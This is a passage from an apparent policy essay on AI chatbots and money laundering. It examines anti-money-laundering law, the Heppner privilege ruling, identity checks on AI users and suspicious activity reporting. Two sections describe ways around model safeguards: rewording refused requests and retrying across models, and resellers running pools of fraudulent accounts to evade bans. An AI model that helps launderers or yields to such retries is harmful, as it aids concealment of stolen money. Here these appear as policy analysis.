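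The formula assumes that the 400 requests are independent. Requests to 400 different law firms roughly meet that condition, but sending one message to one model 400 times mostly shows how that model reacts to that message. The researchers would need many wordings and several models, and even then the real margin would be somewhat wider than the formula gives.

The low-risk profile could change what the gap means. These figures are also invented:

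| Who answers | Helps the software founder | Helps the minister's adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Professionals | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

In this example, models help the corrupt client more often than professionals do, but they are also much better at distinguishing him from the honest one. Professionals help him less mainly because they help everyone less. An AI company could build on the model's existing ability to distinguish the two, for example by training it to refuse more of the requests it identifies as suspicious. Professionals would first have to pay attention to who the client is, and Findley and his colleagues found that company agents and banks rarely did.

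### The cost of asking again

Even a well-designed comparison of single requests would miss an advantage that models give a persistent client. If a model refuses, the client can reword the question and try again within a minute, or take it to another model. If each attempt had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³). The real figure would be lower because the attempts aren't independent, and a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse a similar one.

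Company agents are nearly as easy to ask as a model. Their Dodgy Shopping Count is 10, so a client can send ten emails in an afternoon and wait. Lawyers take more effort. The Global Witness investigator had to approach 50 firms to get 13 meetings, and everyone he met could have described him to the police. Suppose, to use invented figures, that lawyers help a corrupt client 45 per cent of the time and a model helps 22 per cent of the time. On average, he would need about two meetings with lawyers or between four and five attempts with the model, and he could make all of those attempts before the first lawyer was free to meet him.

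## Does anti-money-laundering law reach AI companies?

In most rich countries, a company formation agent who hears from a corrupt minister's adviser has to find out who the client really is, and must tell the authorities if the answers look suspicious. An AI company whose model receives the same message usually has neither duty. Anti-money-laundering law places these duties on listed professions and services, and lawmakers wrote most of the lists before software could do their work.

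### How private firms became gatekeepers

The United States and Britain passed the first laws against money laundering in 1986, and both covered only drug money. Three years later the G7 countries set up FATF to spread the approach. Moiseienko (2022), in *Does international law prohibit the facilitation of money laundering?*, points out that FATF's recommendations are not binding in international law and that FATF is not an international organisation with its own legal personality. Governments follow the recommendations anyway, because countries review one another's performance. A country that does badly can be put on a "grey" or "black" list, which may endanger its links to the international financial system.

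Anti-money-laundering law applies to businesses known as obliged entities, which must carry out customer due diligence. If an obliged entity suspects laundering, it must also file a confidential suspicious activity report and must not tell the customer about the report.

FATF first set anti-money-laundering duties for banks. In 2003 it extended them to company agents, and to lawyers and accountants when they do particular jobs for clients, such as buying property, managing money or setting up a company or trust. Defending someone in court isn't on the list. Broadly, the listed jobs involve helping to move an asset or change who appears to own it.

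### The rules in late 2026

EU countries already apply these duties to professionals through differing national laws. From 10 July 2027, a single law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), will apply directly in all 27 countries. In mid-November, International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) still gave that start date. Nominee directors and shareholders will have to disclose whom they act for, which matters because lending a name is one of the services a client can't get from an AI model.

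Preparations are uneven. In September, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, finished its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), which contains the detailed rules on client checks. The same month, the European Commission began proceedings against 18 countries over a companion directive. Κωστάκη (2026), in *Καθυστερήσεις σε Κύπρο και άλλα 17 κράτη στη μεταφορά οδηγίας κατά ξεπλύματος*, reports that they had not shown they had fully written its main provisions into national law.

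British law also covers solicitors, accountants and company agents, and the main change there is to who supervises them. Professional bodies and the tax authority share the job, but in October 2025 the government confirmed that a single supervisor would take over, according to *Updated list of high-risk and other monitored jurisdictions as of February 2026* (2026) from AAT, an accountancy body that supervises some of these firms itself. The government chose the Financial Conduct Authority, which already oversees banks, and said the transfer would need new legislation. The new supervisor may be stricter, but the transfer doesn't bring new kinds of business under the rules.

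Australia extended its anti-money-laundering law to lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company agents from 1 July 2026, after leaving lawyers and accountants out for nearly two decades. The law defines who it covers more by service than by profession, so a business that helps someone plan or carry out the creation of a company can be covered even if it employs no lawyers.

The United States is the main exception among rich countries because its anti-money-laundering law places no general duty on lawyers, accountants or company agents to check clients or report suspicions. The ENABLERS Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2021 after the Pandora Papers leak, would have changed this. The original bill also covered publicists who give their clients anonymity or deniability. The House passed a version in 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, but the final bill left it out.

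The Corporate Transparency Act, the 2021 law on disclosing companies' owners, does little to fill the gap. American companies are exempt, so it applies only to foreign companies that register to do business in the United States, and even they don't have to report American owners. Under these rules, neither a New York lawyer nor a chatbot has to ask a minister where he got his money.

### Does an AI product fit the list?

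The EU regulation is the best text for testing this because it is recent and its definitions will soon apply across a large market. The last column is an interpretation of the text, not a court ruling.

| Product | Nearest category | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that explains company law | Lawyers who help plan transactions | No |
| Chatbot sold only as a tax adviser | Anyone whose main business is tax advice | Probably |
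| Formation service that uses a model | Company service provider | Yes |
| General agent that files a user's forms | Company service provider | Unclear |

The category for lawyers includes helping to plan a transaction that sets up a company or trust. A chatbot can do much of that planning, but an AI company falls outside the category, which is limited to notaries, lawyers and other independent legal professionals. Even a solicitor in Britain can give some legal advice without triggering the rules, so it would be odd if a chatbot's general explanation triggered them.

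The rules for tax advice are different. The European Union's anti-money-laundering law covers any person or company whose "principal business or professional activity" is giving help or advice on tax. OpenAI and Google don't fit this description, since tax is a tiny part of what people ask their models about. A start-up that sells only an AI tax adviser probably does, even if it rents the model from OpenAI. A customer could then face client checks when he buys tax advice from the start-up, but not when he gets the same answer from the same model through ChatGPT.

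EU anti-money-laundering law clearly covers anyone who forms companies for others as a business, whatever tools they use. Meow, an American firm, lets customers have an AI agent form a company. It would be an obliged entity if it offered this service as an EU business.

Using a model to vet those customers brings a further duty. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, notes that under the regulation an AI system's decision to accept or refuse a client needs "meaningful human intervention", and that the client can ask for an explanation and challenge the result. His experiment supports keeping a person involved. After he excluded some faulty test records, three open-weight models reviewing possible matches with sanctions lists wrongly cleared 1.6 to 2.2 per cent of the listed people. A simple rule based on dates of birth missed none of them, but flagged more innocent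 customers.

The law is hard to apply to an agent that can do almost anything on the web. Suppose a user tells it to register a company, and it fills in and submits the forms. A person who did this for strangers for a fee would be a company service provider. On one reading, the AI company is one too, because it forms companies for third parties as part of its business. On the other, the user is forming his own company with a tool, as he might with a browser.

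The second reading seems more natural for a general-purpose agent, but it becomes harder to defend if the AI company advertises company formation, charges for it or connects its agent to a registry. The definition also covers arranging for someone else to act as a director or nominee shareholder, so a firm that sold AI agents for recruiting and managing nominees would struggle to argue that it only makes tools.

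Britain may partly settle whether anti-money-laundering law reaches AI companies through its company registry. A 2023 law provides for the registry to accept filings from businesses acting for others only if they are authorised agents, which must be under anti-money-laundering supervision. An AI company that filed in its own name would need that status. But if an AI agent filed through the founder's own login, the filings would appear to come from the founder.

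Australia's wording could reach further than Europe's because it doesn't require the provider to belong to a profession. A model that helps a user plan a particular company arguably provides a listed service, while one that explains companies in general probably doesn't. The provider would also need a sufficient connection with Australia.

### Who knows what the chatbot was told?

A business outside the gatekeeper rules can still commit money laundering. In Britain, it is an offence to become involved in an arrangement that you know or suspect helps someone else keep or use criminal property, and the maximum sentence is 14 years. The main American offence requires knowledge that the money came from some form of crime. Under the EU's definition, laundering includes aiding and abetting, and courts can infer knowledge from the circumstances.

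A solicitor who sets up a company for a minister's nephew after he tells her the money is a bribe knows about the bribe, but if he tells a chatbot instead, it is unclear whether anyone knows. The model isn't a legal person, so nobody can charge it. Courts normally look for a company's knowledge in its managers and employees, and in most cases none of them will have read the conversation.

AI companies know in a general way that some of their users are criminals, but so does a telephone company. The US Supreme Court considered this kind of knowledge in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case that relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack brought against social media companies. It held unanimously that the companies had not aided the attack by failing to remove the group's supporters from services open to everybody. AI companies could use the same reasoning, but it would fit them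 less well, because a model that writes a tailored plan for a launderer helps him more than a site that hosts his posts.

The position changes if an employee reads a flagged conversation and leaves the account open. Someone at the company then knows about a particular user, and in Britain even suspicion might be enough. This gives companies an incentive not to review conversations. American courts limit that incentive with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a defendant as knowing something if he believed it was very likely and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Weak monitoring alone probably wouldn't qualify.

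A legislature could remove the obstacle by presuming knowledge. Delaware's draft law on software-run companies, for example, treats a company as knowing whatever its AI agent knows. If the same presumption applied to model developers, a developer would be treated as knowing every confession typed into its chatbot, and the model's wrong guess about a user's intentions could become evidence against the developer.

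Sanctions law is stricter. In the United States, criminal penalties require a wilful breach, but civil fines don't require knowledge, so an American AI company could be fined for selling a subscription to a sanctioned oligarch, whatever he used the model for. AI companies therefore have good reason to screen paying customers against sanctions lists, though screening won't catch an unlisted relative who pays with his own card.

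### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a plan to let prosecutors charge the company behind a chatbot that takes part in a crime. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), it would apply to businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with practical control over its training or safety settings. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* says a court could also order payments to victims or suspend a company's activity in the state. Lawmakers won't consider the plan before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

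The cases behind the proposal involve violence. Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*. The state also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, alleging they misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and neglected risks to children. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) describes a later filing in that case.

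How far Uthmeier's proposal would reach into money laundering depends on its wording. The Capitolist notes that his office released no full text and didn't specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. News reports describe the proposal in ways that would have very different effects. CBS News refers to products that "aid or abet" crimes, while FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) refers to products that criminals use to facilitate them.

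Aiding and abetting normally requires an intention to help the crime succeed, so under a statute built on it, prosecutors would still have to find somebody at the company who knew. A statute covering any product used to facilitate a crime would remove that problem but create a larger one, because a company could be liable if its model gave a minister's nephew the same explanation of holding companies that it gave the founder of a software firm. The company's safest response would be to stop answering such questions from anyone.

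A law could fall between these versions by punishing a company that had specific warnings about a user and did nothing, or that released a model after finding in its own tests that the model would readily plan crimes. Uthmeier's own description of the problem is closer to this, because he talks about a chatbot that "walks someone through the plan", which is tailored help rather than general information.

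### Privilege and the chat log

EU law protects confidentiality between lawyers and clients, within limits. Lawyers don't have to report what they learn while working out a client's legal position or representing the client in court. They lose this protection if they take part in money laundering, give advice for that purpose, or know that the client wants the advice for that purpose. American law similarly doesn't protect the confidentiality of advice that furthers a crime or fraud.

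A minister who tells his lawyer the truth about a laundering plan therefore has less protection than he may think. But investigators usually have to learn that the conversation took place and then persuade a court that the crime-fraud exception applies, whereas with a chatbot they may only have to find the saved chat.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could read documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude (Rakoff, 2026). He believed he was the first judge in the country to decide the question. Prosecutors accuse the defendant, a Texas executive named Bradley Heppner, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he has pleaded not guilty. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his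 lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges when they searched his home.

He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, which alone defeated the claim of privilege. The conversations weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on what users typed and to disclose data to others, including government regulators. Heppner also hadn't used Claude on his lawyers' instructions, so it didn't help that he had meant to discuss the results with them. For much the same reason, a separate protection for lawyers' case preparation didn't cover the documents. Even facts that his lawyers had told him in confidence lost their protection when he typed them into Claude.

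Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask what would happen to a defendant who used an AI translator. Others think the judge was right about privilege. They see using a chatbot as more like talking to somebody than writing notes to yourself, a view summed up in the title of the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*.

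Heppner's case doesn't settle the law nationwide. A federal court in Michigan reached a contrasting result in a civil case about a litigant who had no lawyer and used ChatGPT, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group. The group also says Rakoff left several questions open, including what happens when a lawyer uses the AI or when the tool isn't open to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning extends to some business versions of chatbots that let non-lawyers ask legal questions.

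Someone planning to hide money could run an open-weight model at home. That would remove the argument about Anthropic's privacy policy, but the model still wouldn't be a lawyer, and the police might still get the conversation. Heppner's documents came from his own house, not from Anthropic's servers, so a local model protects its user only if he also leaves nothing on his devices.

A client has a better chance of keeping AI advice privileged if he works through a law firm. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, like an accountant whom a lawyer hires to explain a client's books. But the client would then be paying a professional who knows his name and who, in Europe, Britain or Australia, may have to check where his money came from before helping to set up a company.

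### Should AI companies become obliged entities?

Lawmakers have extended anti-money-laundering rules to unlikely businesses before. FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency firms in 2018 and 2019. The EU's rules cover football agents and companies that help foreigners obtain residence by investing. The EU said it added crypto and crowdfunding firms because criminals can misuse them and the firms are well placed to notice the misuse.

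An AI company might also be well placed to detect laundering. A bank first sees a shell company when somebody applies for an account, after the owner has had weeks to prepare a story that a model may have helped write. AI companies are also few and rich, and already employ people to look for misuse, so a supervisor could monitor them more easily than it could monitor thousands of small law firms.

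Another argument for covering AI companies is fairness to human professionals. If an accountant has to check a client before helping him set up a company but a chatbot doesn't, the rules push both honest and dishonest clients towards the chatbot. The honest ones switch to avoid paperwork, and losing their fees makes it harder for careful firms to compete.

But several of the EU's reasons for exempting some businesses also fit AI companies. The regulation exempts insurance intermediaries who work under an insurer's responsibility and don't handle clients' money, because they can't carry out meaningful checks or spot suspicious transactions. The duties apply to most crypto services, with an exception for advice. A general AI company likewise gives advice and handles no client money. It also can't compare what a user says with what he later does, which a bank must do to monitor its customers.

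The EU's experience with shopkeepers is also discouraging. An earlier law covered anyone who sold goods for more than €10,000 in cash. The new regulation drops most of these traders because they understood their duties poorly, had little supervision and reported few suspicions. It instead bans cash payments above €10,000. Large AI companies would probably do better than shopkeepers, but FATF's rules seem to have changed behaviour very little in ten years even among company agents, who are specialists.

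Privacy is a more serious objection. Each EU country has a financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives reports of suspicious activity. These units can demand information from any obliged entity, even one that has reported nothing, and usually get an answer within five working days. They get account records from banks, but they could ask an AI company for conversations, which may also cover a user's health, marriage and politics. FATF's standards apply almost everywhere, so placing a duty on AI companies under them might give the same power to agencies that kleptocrats control. Those agencies could use it against an opposition politician who had asked a chatbot how to move her savings abroad, while leaving the president's family alone.

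If AI companies had to report suspicions without the exemption that lawyers have for legal advice, people who can't afford a lawyer would have less secrecy than those who can. But the exemption would let an AI company treat a large share of the relevant conversations as protected, because asking whether an arrangement is legal is a common way to begin planning one. The duty to report would then produce few reports.

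FATF has been cautious about companies that handle communications rather than money. In June 2026 it approved a publication on terrorists who raise funds through social media, messaging and streaming services. FATF (2026) announced that the publication's recommendations include more engagement with those companies.

The case for extending the rules is much stronger for firms that sell a listed service than for general AI companies. Lawmakers could cover anyone whose main business is to plan companies and trusts, as the EU already does for tax advice. That would include a start-up selling an AI trust planner without affecting ChatGPT. They could also specify that a firm offering to file company documents through an agent is a company service provider. Both changes would put the duty on a business that has a paying client and a particular company to ask about.

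General-purpose models would still not be covered, and some launderers would use them for that reason. These launderers would still need a company agent to supply an address or a bank to open an account, and in most rich countries those businesses already have to ask who the owner is. In the United States, the bank may be the only one that has to ask, so extending the law to American company agents and lawyers would probably do more to prevent laundering than extending it to AI companies.

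## Would identity checks on AI users help?

Banks start with a know-your-customer (KYC) check because they can do little about a suspicious client until they know who the client is. Anti-money-laundering law doesn't require AI companies to run these checks, but some already ask certain users for a photo ID and a selfie. The idea spread from banks to firms that rent out computing power, where the concern was Chinese access to advanced chips rather than money laundering, and then to AI companies.

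### From banks to data centres

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips over the internet, and American cloud providers didn't have to verify who was renting. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring providers to verify their biggest customers. Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

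Their scheme would apply to customers who buy more than a set total amount of computing. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A cloud provider would have to identify any such customer, along with its directors and beneficial owners. It would ask in broad terms what the computing was for and watch for use that didn't fit the answer. A customer whose funding was unclear might have to explain it or lose access. The provider would also report high-risk customers to the government.

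Egan and Heim's proposal to check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of computing is close to what banks do. It would do little to stop laundering, though, because asking a model how a trust works takes far less than $50 million of computing. The proposal leaves out people who only use finished models, and Egan and Heim accept that some dangerous models take too little computing to reach the threshold.

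American banks often failed to file the reports the law required until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, but customers became more evasive, and some split up their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim expected some buyers of computing power to divide up their projects in the same way.

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, whether or not those customers were training large models. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the rule to two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services.

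The cloud rule seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The Commerce Department did issue a rule on chips in early 2025, which, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, included a "Know Your Customer" vetting form for the advanced chip trade.

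The Remote Access Security Act, which was in a congressional committee in June (Fortune, 2026), would restrict foreign access to American technology through the cloud when that access could seriously endanger national security. The bill covers negligent as well as deliberate access, which might push cloud providers to check their customers more carefully. But it is an export control, and there is no sign of a 2026 bill that would require AI companies to identify their users to prevent laundering.

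### What AI companies ask for now

Anthropic checks the identity of only some users. According to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*, the request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine account checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

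An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for example to decide an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or use them to train models. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images, though the help page doesn't specify the period.

Suspicious behaviour can also lead to a check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives two examples: signs that someone is reselling access, and use from a country where Claude isn't available, such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

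In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using its advanced models through its developer platform, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes separate business and identity checks, and a product may require either or both. For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name and address and describes its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these details with official registers, ask for documents and screen the organisation for risk.

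The identity check again involves a physical ID and perhaps a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. People who fail keep the access they already had. OpenAI's page doesn't say who examines the documents or what is kept, but a developer's post on the company's forum, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, calls it "the Persona verification". OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that individual users must also occasionally show ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services, and that the company can't make exceptions.

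In its September report, Anthropic argues that approving users in advance is the only safe way for AI companies to offer a model's most advanced biological abilities, and mentions that other companies have taken similar steps. Research on a toxin may lead to a painkiller or a weapon, and Anthropic's automatic filters can't reliably detect which one a scientist intends. The company therefore wants to see evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and to keep enough data to spot misuse later. In its conclusions on biology, it doesn't explain who would review applications or how long it would keep the data.

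Approval schemes that rely on someone vouching for the user, as a university can for a biologist, would be hard to copy for company law. The owner of two small software firms who wants to know how a holding company works has nobody to vouch for them.

### What a passport doesn't tell

Full customer due diligence covers much more than identity. The table compares it with the cloud proposal and with the information the two AI companies say they request from organisations.

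| | Bank | Egan and Heim's scheme | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beneficial owner | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Purpose | Yes | In outline | Activities or intended use | Not listed |
| Source of funds | For riskier clients | If unclear | Not listed | Not listed |
| Later conduct | Transactions | Amount and pattern of computing | Separate misuse monitoring | Separate misuse monitoring |

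OpenAI's risk screening may cover more than it lists, but neither company says it asks who ultimately owns an organisation, which is the most important question in anti-money-laundering law.

A minister's nephew would easily pass an identity check because he has his own genuine passport. A person hired to ask the AI questions for him would also pass, and may not know whose money is involved.

Asking the nephew everything a bank asks wouldn't help much either. He is the real owner of his account. He can say it is for personal use, as most people would, and he may pay for it from a legitimate salary. A bank asks where money came from because it is about to handle that money, but an AI company receives only the subscription fee, not the stolen millions. Of the items in the table, only his later conduct could expose him.

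An AI company could also search for his name in the databases that banks use to find politically exposed persons and their relatives. This might help a model tell him apart from a software founder who asks the same question. But ministers' relatives have ordinary reasons to ask about companies, many people share their names, and the assistant wouldn't appear in the databases.

Identity checks may do more good after something has gone wrong. If each user can verify only one account, a banned launderer can't simply open another with the same company. A verified name would also help the police connect a conversation to a person, and knowing this might stop some people from asking incriminating questions. The benefit is smaller for users who pay by card, since the bank that issued the card has normally checked their identity already.

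### Resold and pooled accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but many people there use it anyway. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who resell access. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, names Ant Financial among the large companies that had unauthorised access to Anthropic's coding tool.

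The biggest case Anthropic has described involves Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Anthropic says that people affiliated with Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models, a practice called distillation. They used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned those, they quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

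Anthropic had given different figures in an earlier letter, counting almost 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The September report does not give the size of the second pool, so the two account counts may cover different things.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the letter, or to the Associated Press in September, after the FBI and two other American agencies had named it in a public warning about distillation. The Chinese government did respond to that warning. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson urging the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that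 the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use. The ministry had responded in much the same way to an earlier accusation against Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has asked for tougher export controls, so it has a stake in the accusation. It could see the accounts and what they did, which is good evidence that someone was running them in bulk. Outsiders can't check as easily whether that was Alibaba. The American agencies reached the same conclusion, but they may have relied partly on what AI companies told them.

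The case shows how much demand there is for getting around restrictions, but not whether identity checks work, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the accounts had passed one. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists brokers who create fake credentials among the gray market's participants. It also warns that the market may exploit people who supply their biometric data, such as face scans, a role similar to that of nominee directors.

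Strict checks would still make large pools more expensive. Suppose each account needed a different real person, and each person charged $50 (an invented price). A pool of 5,000 accounts would then cost $250,000 to set up, and the same again after every mass ban. That might not stop a company the size of Alibaba, but it would hurt small resellers. The minister's nephew, however, needs only one account and can use his own passport for free. Identity checks therefore work best against people who need thousands of accounts, and would do less to stop someone hiding a fortune.

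A verified account may also be used by someone other than the person who was verified. Anthropic found one account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A passport check on the account holder would have identified the reseller but not the customer who wrote the application.

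Organisations can hide in the same way. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran a resale service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. A shell company has a legal name, an address and a registration number, so it could provide everything on Anthropic's list for organisations. Asking for the beneficial owner might have revealed MiniMax, or only a nominee.

### Who would lose from stricter checks

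Identity checks favour people with valid, current documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject expired documents, temporary paper licences and digital IDs. A minister's family can easily renew a passport, but an exiled critic may have trouble because the government she criticises issues it. Refugees may have no passport.

Checks can also fail for trivial reasons. The developer who wrote on OpenAI's forum had used a Taiwanese identity card, which is in Chinese, while his account was in English. The system reported a mismatch and blocked him from trying again with his passport. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but OpenAI's page confirms that staff can't manually override a result or explain a particular decision. Losing access to one advanced model is a nuisance for a developer, but being shut out of every AI assistant, if all of them required a check, would be much worse.

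Identity checks on AI users reduce privacy mainly by linking a person's name to her conversations, whereas a bank's checks link it to her payments. A pseudonymous account gives imperfect protection, since people reveal a lot about themselves as they type, but it makes a particular dissident harder to find. Anthropic says it will disclose identity data when valid legal process requires it, which is less reassuring to dissidents and others who may not trust the court issuing the order.

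A theft of the data would also do lasting harm, because victims can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, so a thief who broke into Anthropic's own systems wouldn't find them there. But each AI company that hires Persona makes it a more attractive target.

Stricter checks might drive vulnerable people to less private services. People whom Anthropic refuses can still go to a reseller, and according to Anthropic's report, some resellers save their users' conversations and sell them to AI laboratories. A Chinese or Iranian dissident who buys access this way may avoid showing Anthropic a passport, but she gives her questions to a business that nobody supervises.

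Identity checks also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because he has no account to verify. A rule like the Commerce Department's might identify a foreign customer who rented an American server to run a large model, but not someone running a small one on a laptop. Identity checks make more sense when the best commercial models can do something dangerous that open-weight models can't. This may be true of some work in biology and hacking, where Anthropic has added extra safeguards, but it is hardly true of company law.

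### Checks on companies and payments

To hide assets, somebody who has received advice still has to form a company, sign for an asset or move money. A check at one of those points would catch people whether they got the advice from Claude, a model running on their own laptop or a relative. It would also inconvenience far fewer people who have nothing to do with laundering than identity checks on AI users would.

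Invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 want to hide stolen money. Checking every user would mean 100,000 checks for each launderer. Now suppose that its agents form a million companies a year, 500 of them for launderers. Checking only the people who form companies would mean 2,000 checks for each launderer. These checks would also be more useful, because the AI company could ask each customer who owns the particular company being formed.

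Identity checks wouldn't be enough on their own. Registries have begun to verify directors' identities, but real people can still lend their names to someone else's company. When Findley and his colleagues tested company agents and banks, many agents ignored the rules, and the banks barely distinguished risky companies from harmless ones. The history of American bank reporting suggests that penalties change such behaviour more than new rules do. But American company agents have no general duty to identify their clients, so they can't be penalised for failing to do so.

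Checks on payments have an advantage over checks on AI users because they examine the money itself. A bank can ask why $2 million has arrived from a road contractor and hold the payment until it gets an answer. Banks already spend heavily on these checks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that all financial-crime compliance cost $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022, although the figure comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools. Since banks already spend so much on checks, closing gaps such as stablecoin cards issued without proper identity checks would probably achieve more than asking hundreds of millions of chatbot users for their passports.

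An AI agent can explain holding companies to anyone and ask for identification only when the user tells it to register one or make a payment, which is the right place for a check. Meow's formation service already does roughly this, asking for the beneficial owner and verifying identity before the company exists. In 2023, Egan and Heim warned that an AI system might one day try to rent computing power for itself, and they wanted providers to make sure that every customer was a legitimate legal entity. For a company formed by an agent, the provider would also need to know which human will control it, and to ask again if that person changed.

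## Could AI companies detect and report suspicious use?

A bank can't predict much about what customers will do from knowing who they are, so the law also requires banks to monitor customers and report suspicions without telling them. AI companies already monitor for misuse, and sometimes tell the police about users who seem about to hurt someone. Doing the same for money laundering would be harder, because conversations about shell companies usually look innocent, and most of them are.

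### How a bank reports a customer

A bank's software raises an alert when, for example, a customer's payments don't fit what the bank knows about him. An analyst clears the alert or passes it to an investigator, who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. American banks file with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and British ones with a unit of the National Crime Agency. Police and tax investigators can then search the reports.

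British firms can also use a report to ask the agency for a defence against a later laundering charge before they go ahead with a deal. A solicitor might do this if she suspects that a house purchase involves stolen money. In 2024–25, the agency took 2.8 days on average to decide such requests, and the requests kept a record £382.6 million from suspects, according to *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary of the official figures by the legal regulator CILEx Regulation.

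According to FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012), the ban on telling the customer covers anything that would reveal whether a report exists, and breaking it can bring up to five years in prison. FinCEN's reasons are that a leak could warn the suspect, endanger the person who filed and discourage other banks from reporting. Banks can still discuss possible fraud with a customer as long as they don't reveal the report, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*.

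An AI company under the same ban would have to time account closures carefully, because a user who loses his account the day after confessing can guess that the company reported him. Refusals are less of a problem, because if a model openly declines every request of a certain kind, a refusal doesn't reveal whether the company has filed a report.

### What the reports achieve

American businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). British authorities received 866,616 in the year to March 2025. The table uses the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* and covers the newer of two filing systems, which handled 98 per cent of the British reports.

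| Who filed | Reports | Requests for a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with a full licence | 508,817 | 26,118 (5%) |
| Solicitors | 2,189 | 1,286 (59%) |
| Trust or company service providers | 176 | 9 (5%) |
| IT and software businesses | 46 | 12 (26%) |

Company formation agents see shell companies being created, yet they filed only about one in every 5,000 suspicious activity reports in the British figures. In *SAR struck*, Paley calls professional enablers "glaringly underrepresented" in those figures. Some accountants and solicitors also form companies, but their reports are counted under their own professions, so the true gap is smaller than the table suggests. Solicitors seem to report mostly when they need legal protection to complete a deal.

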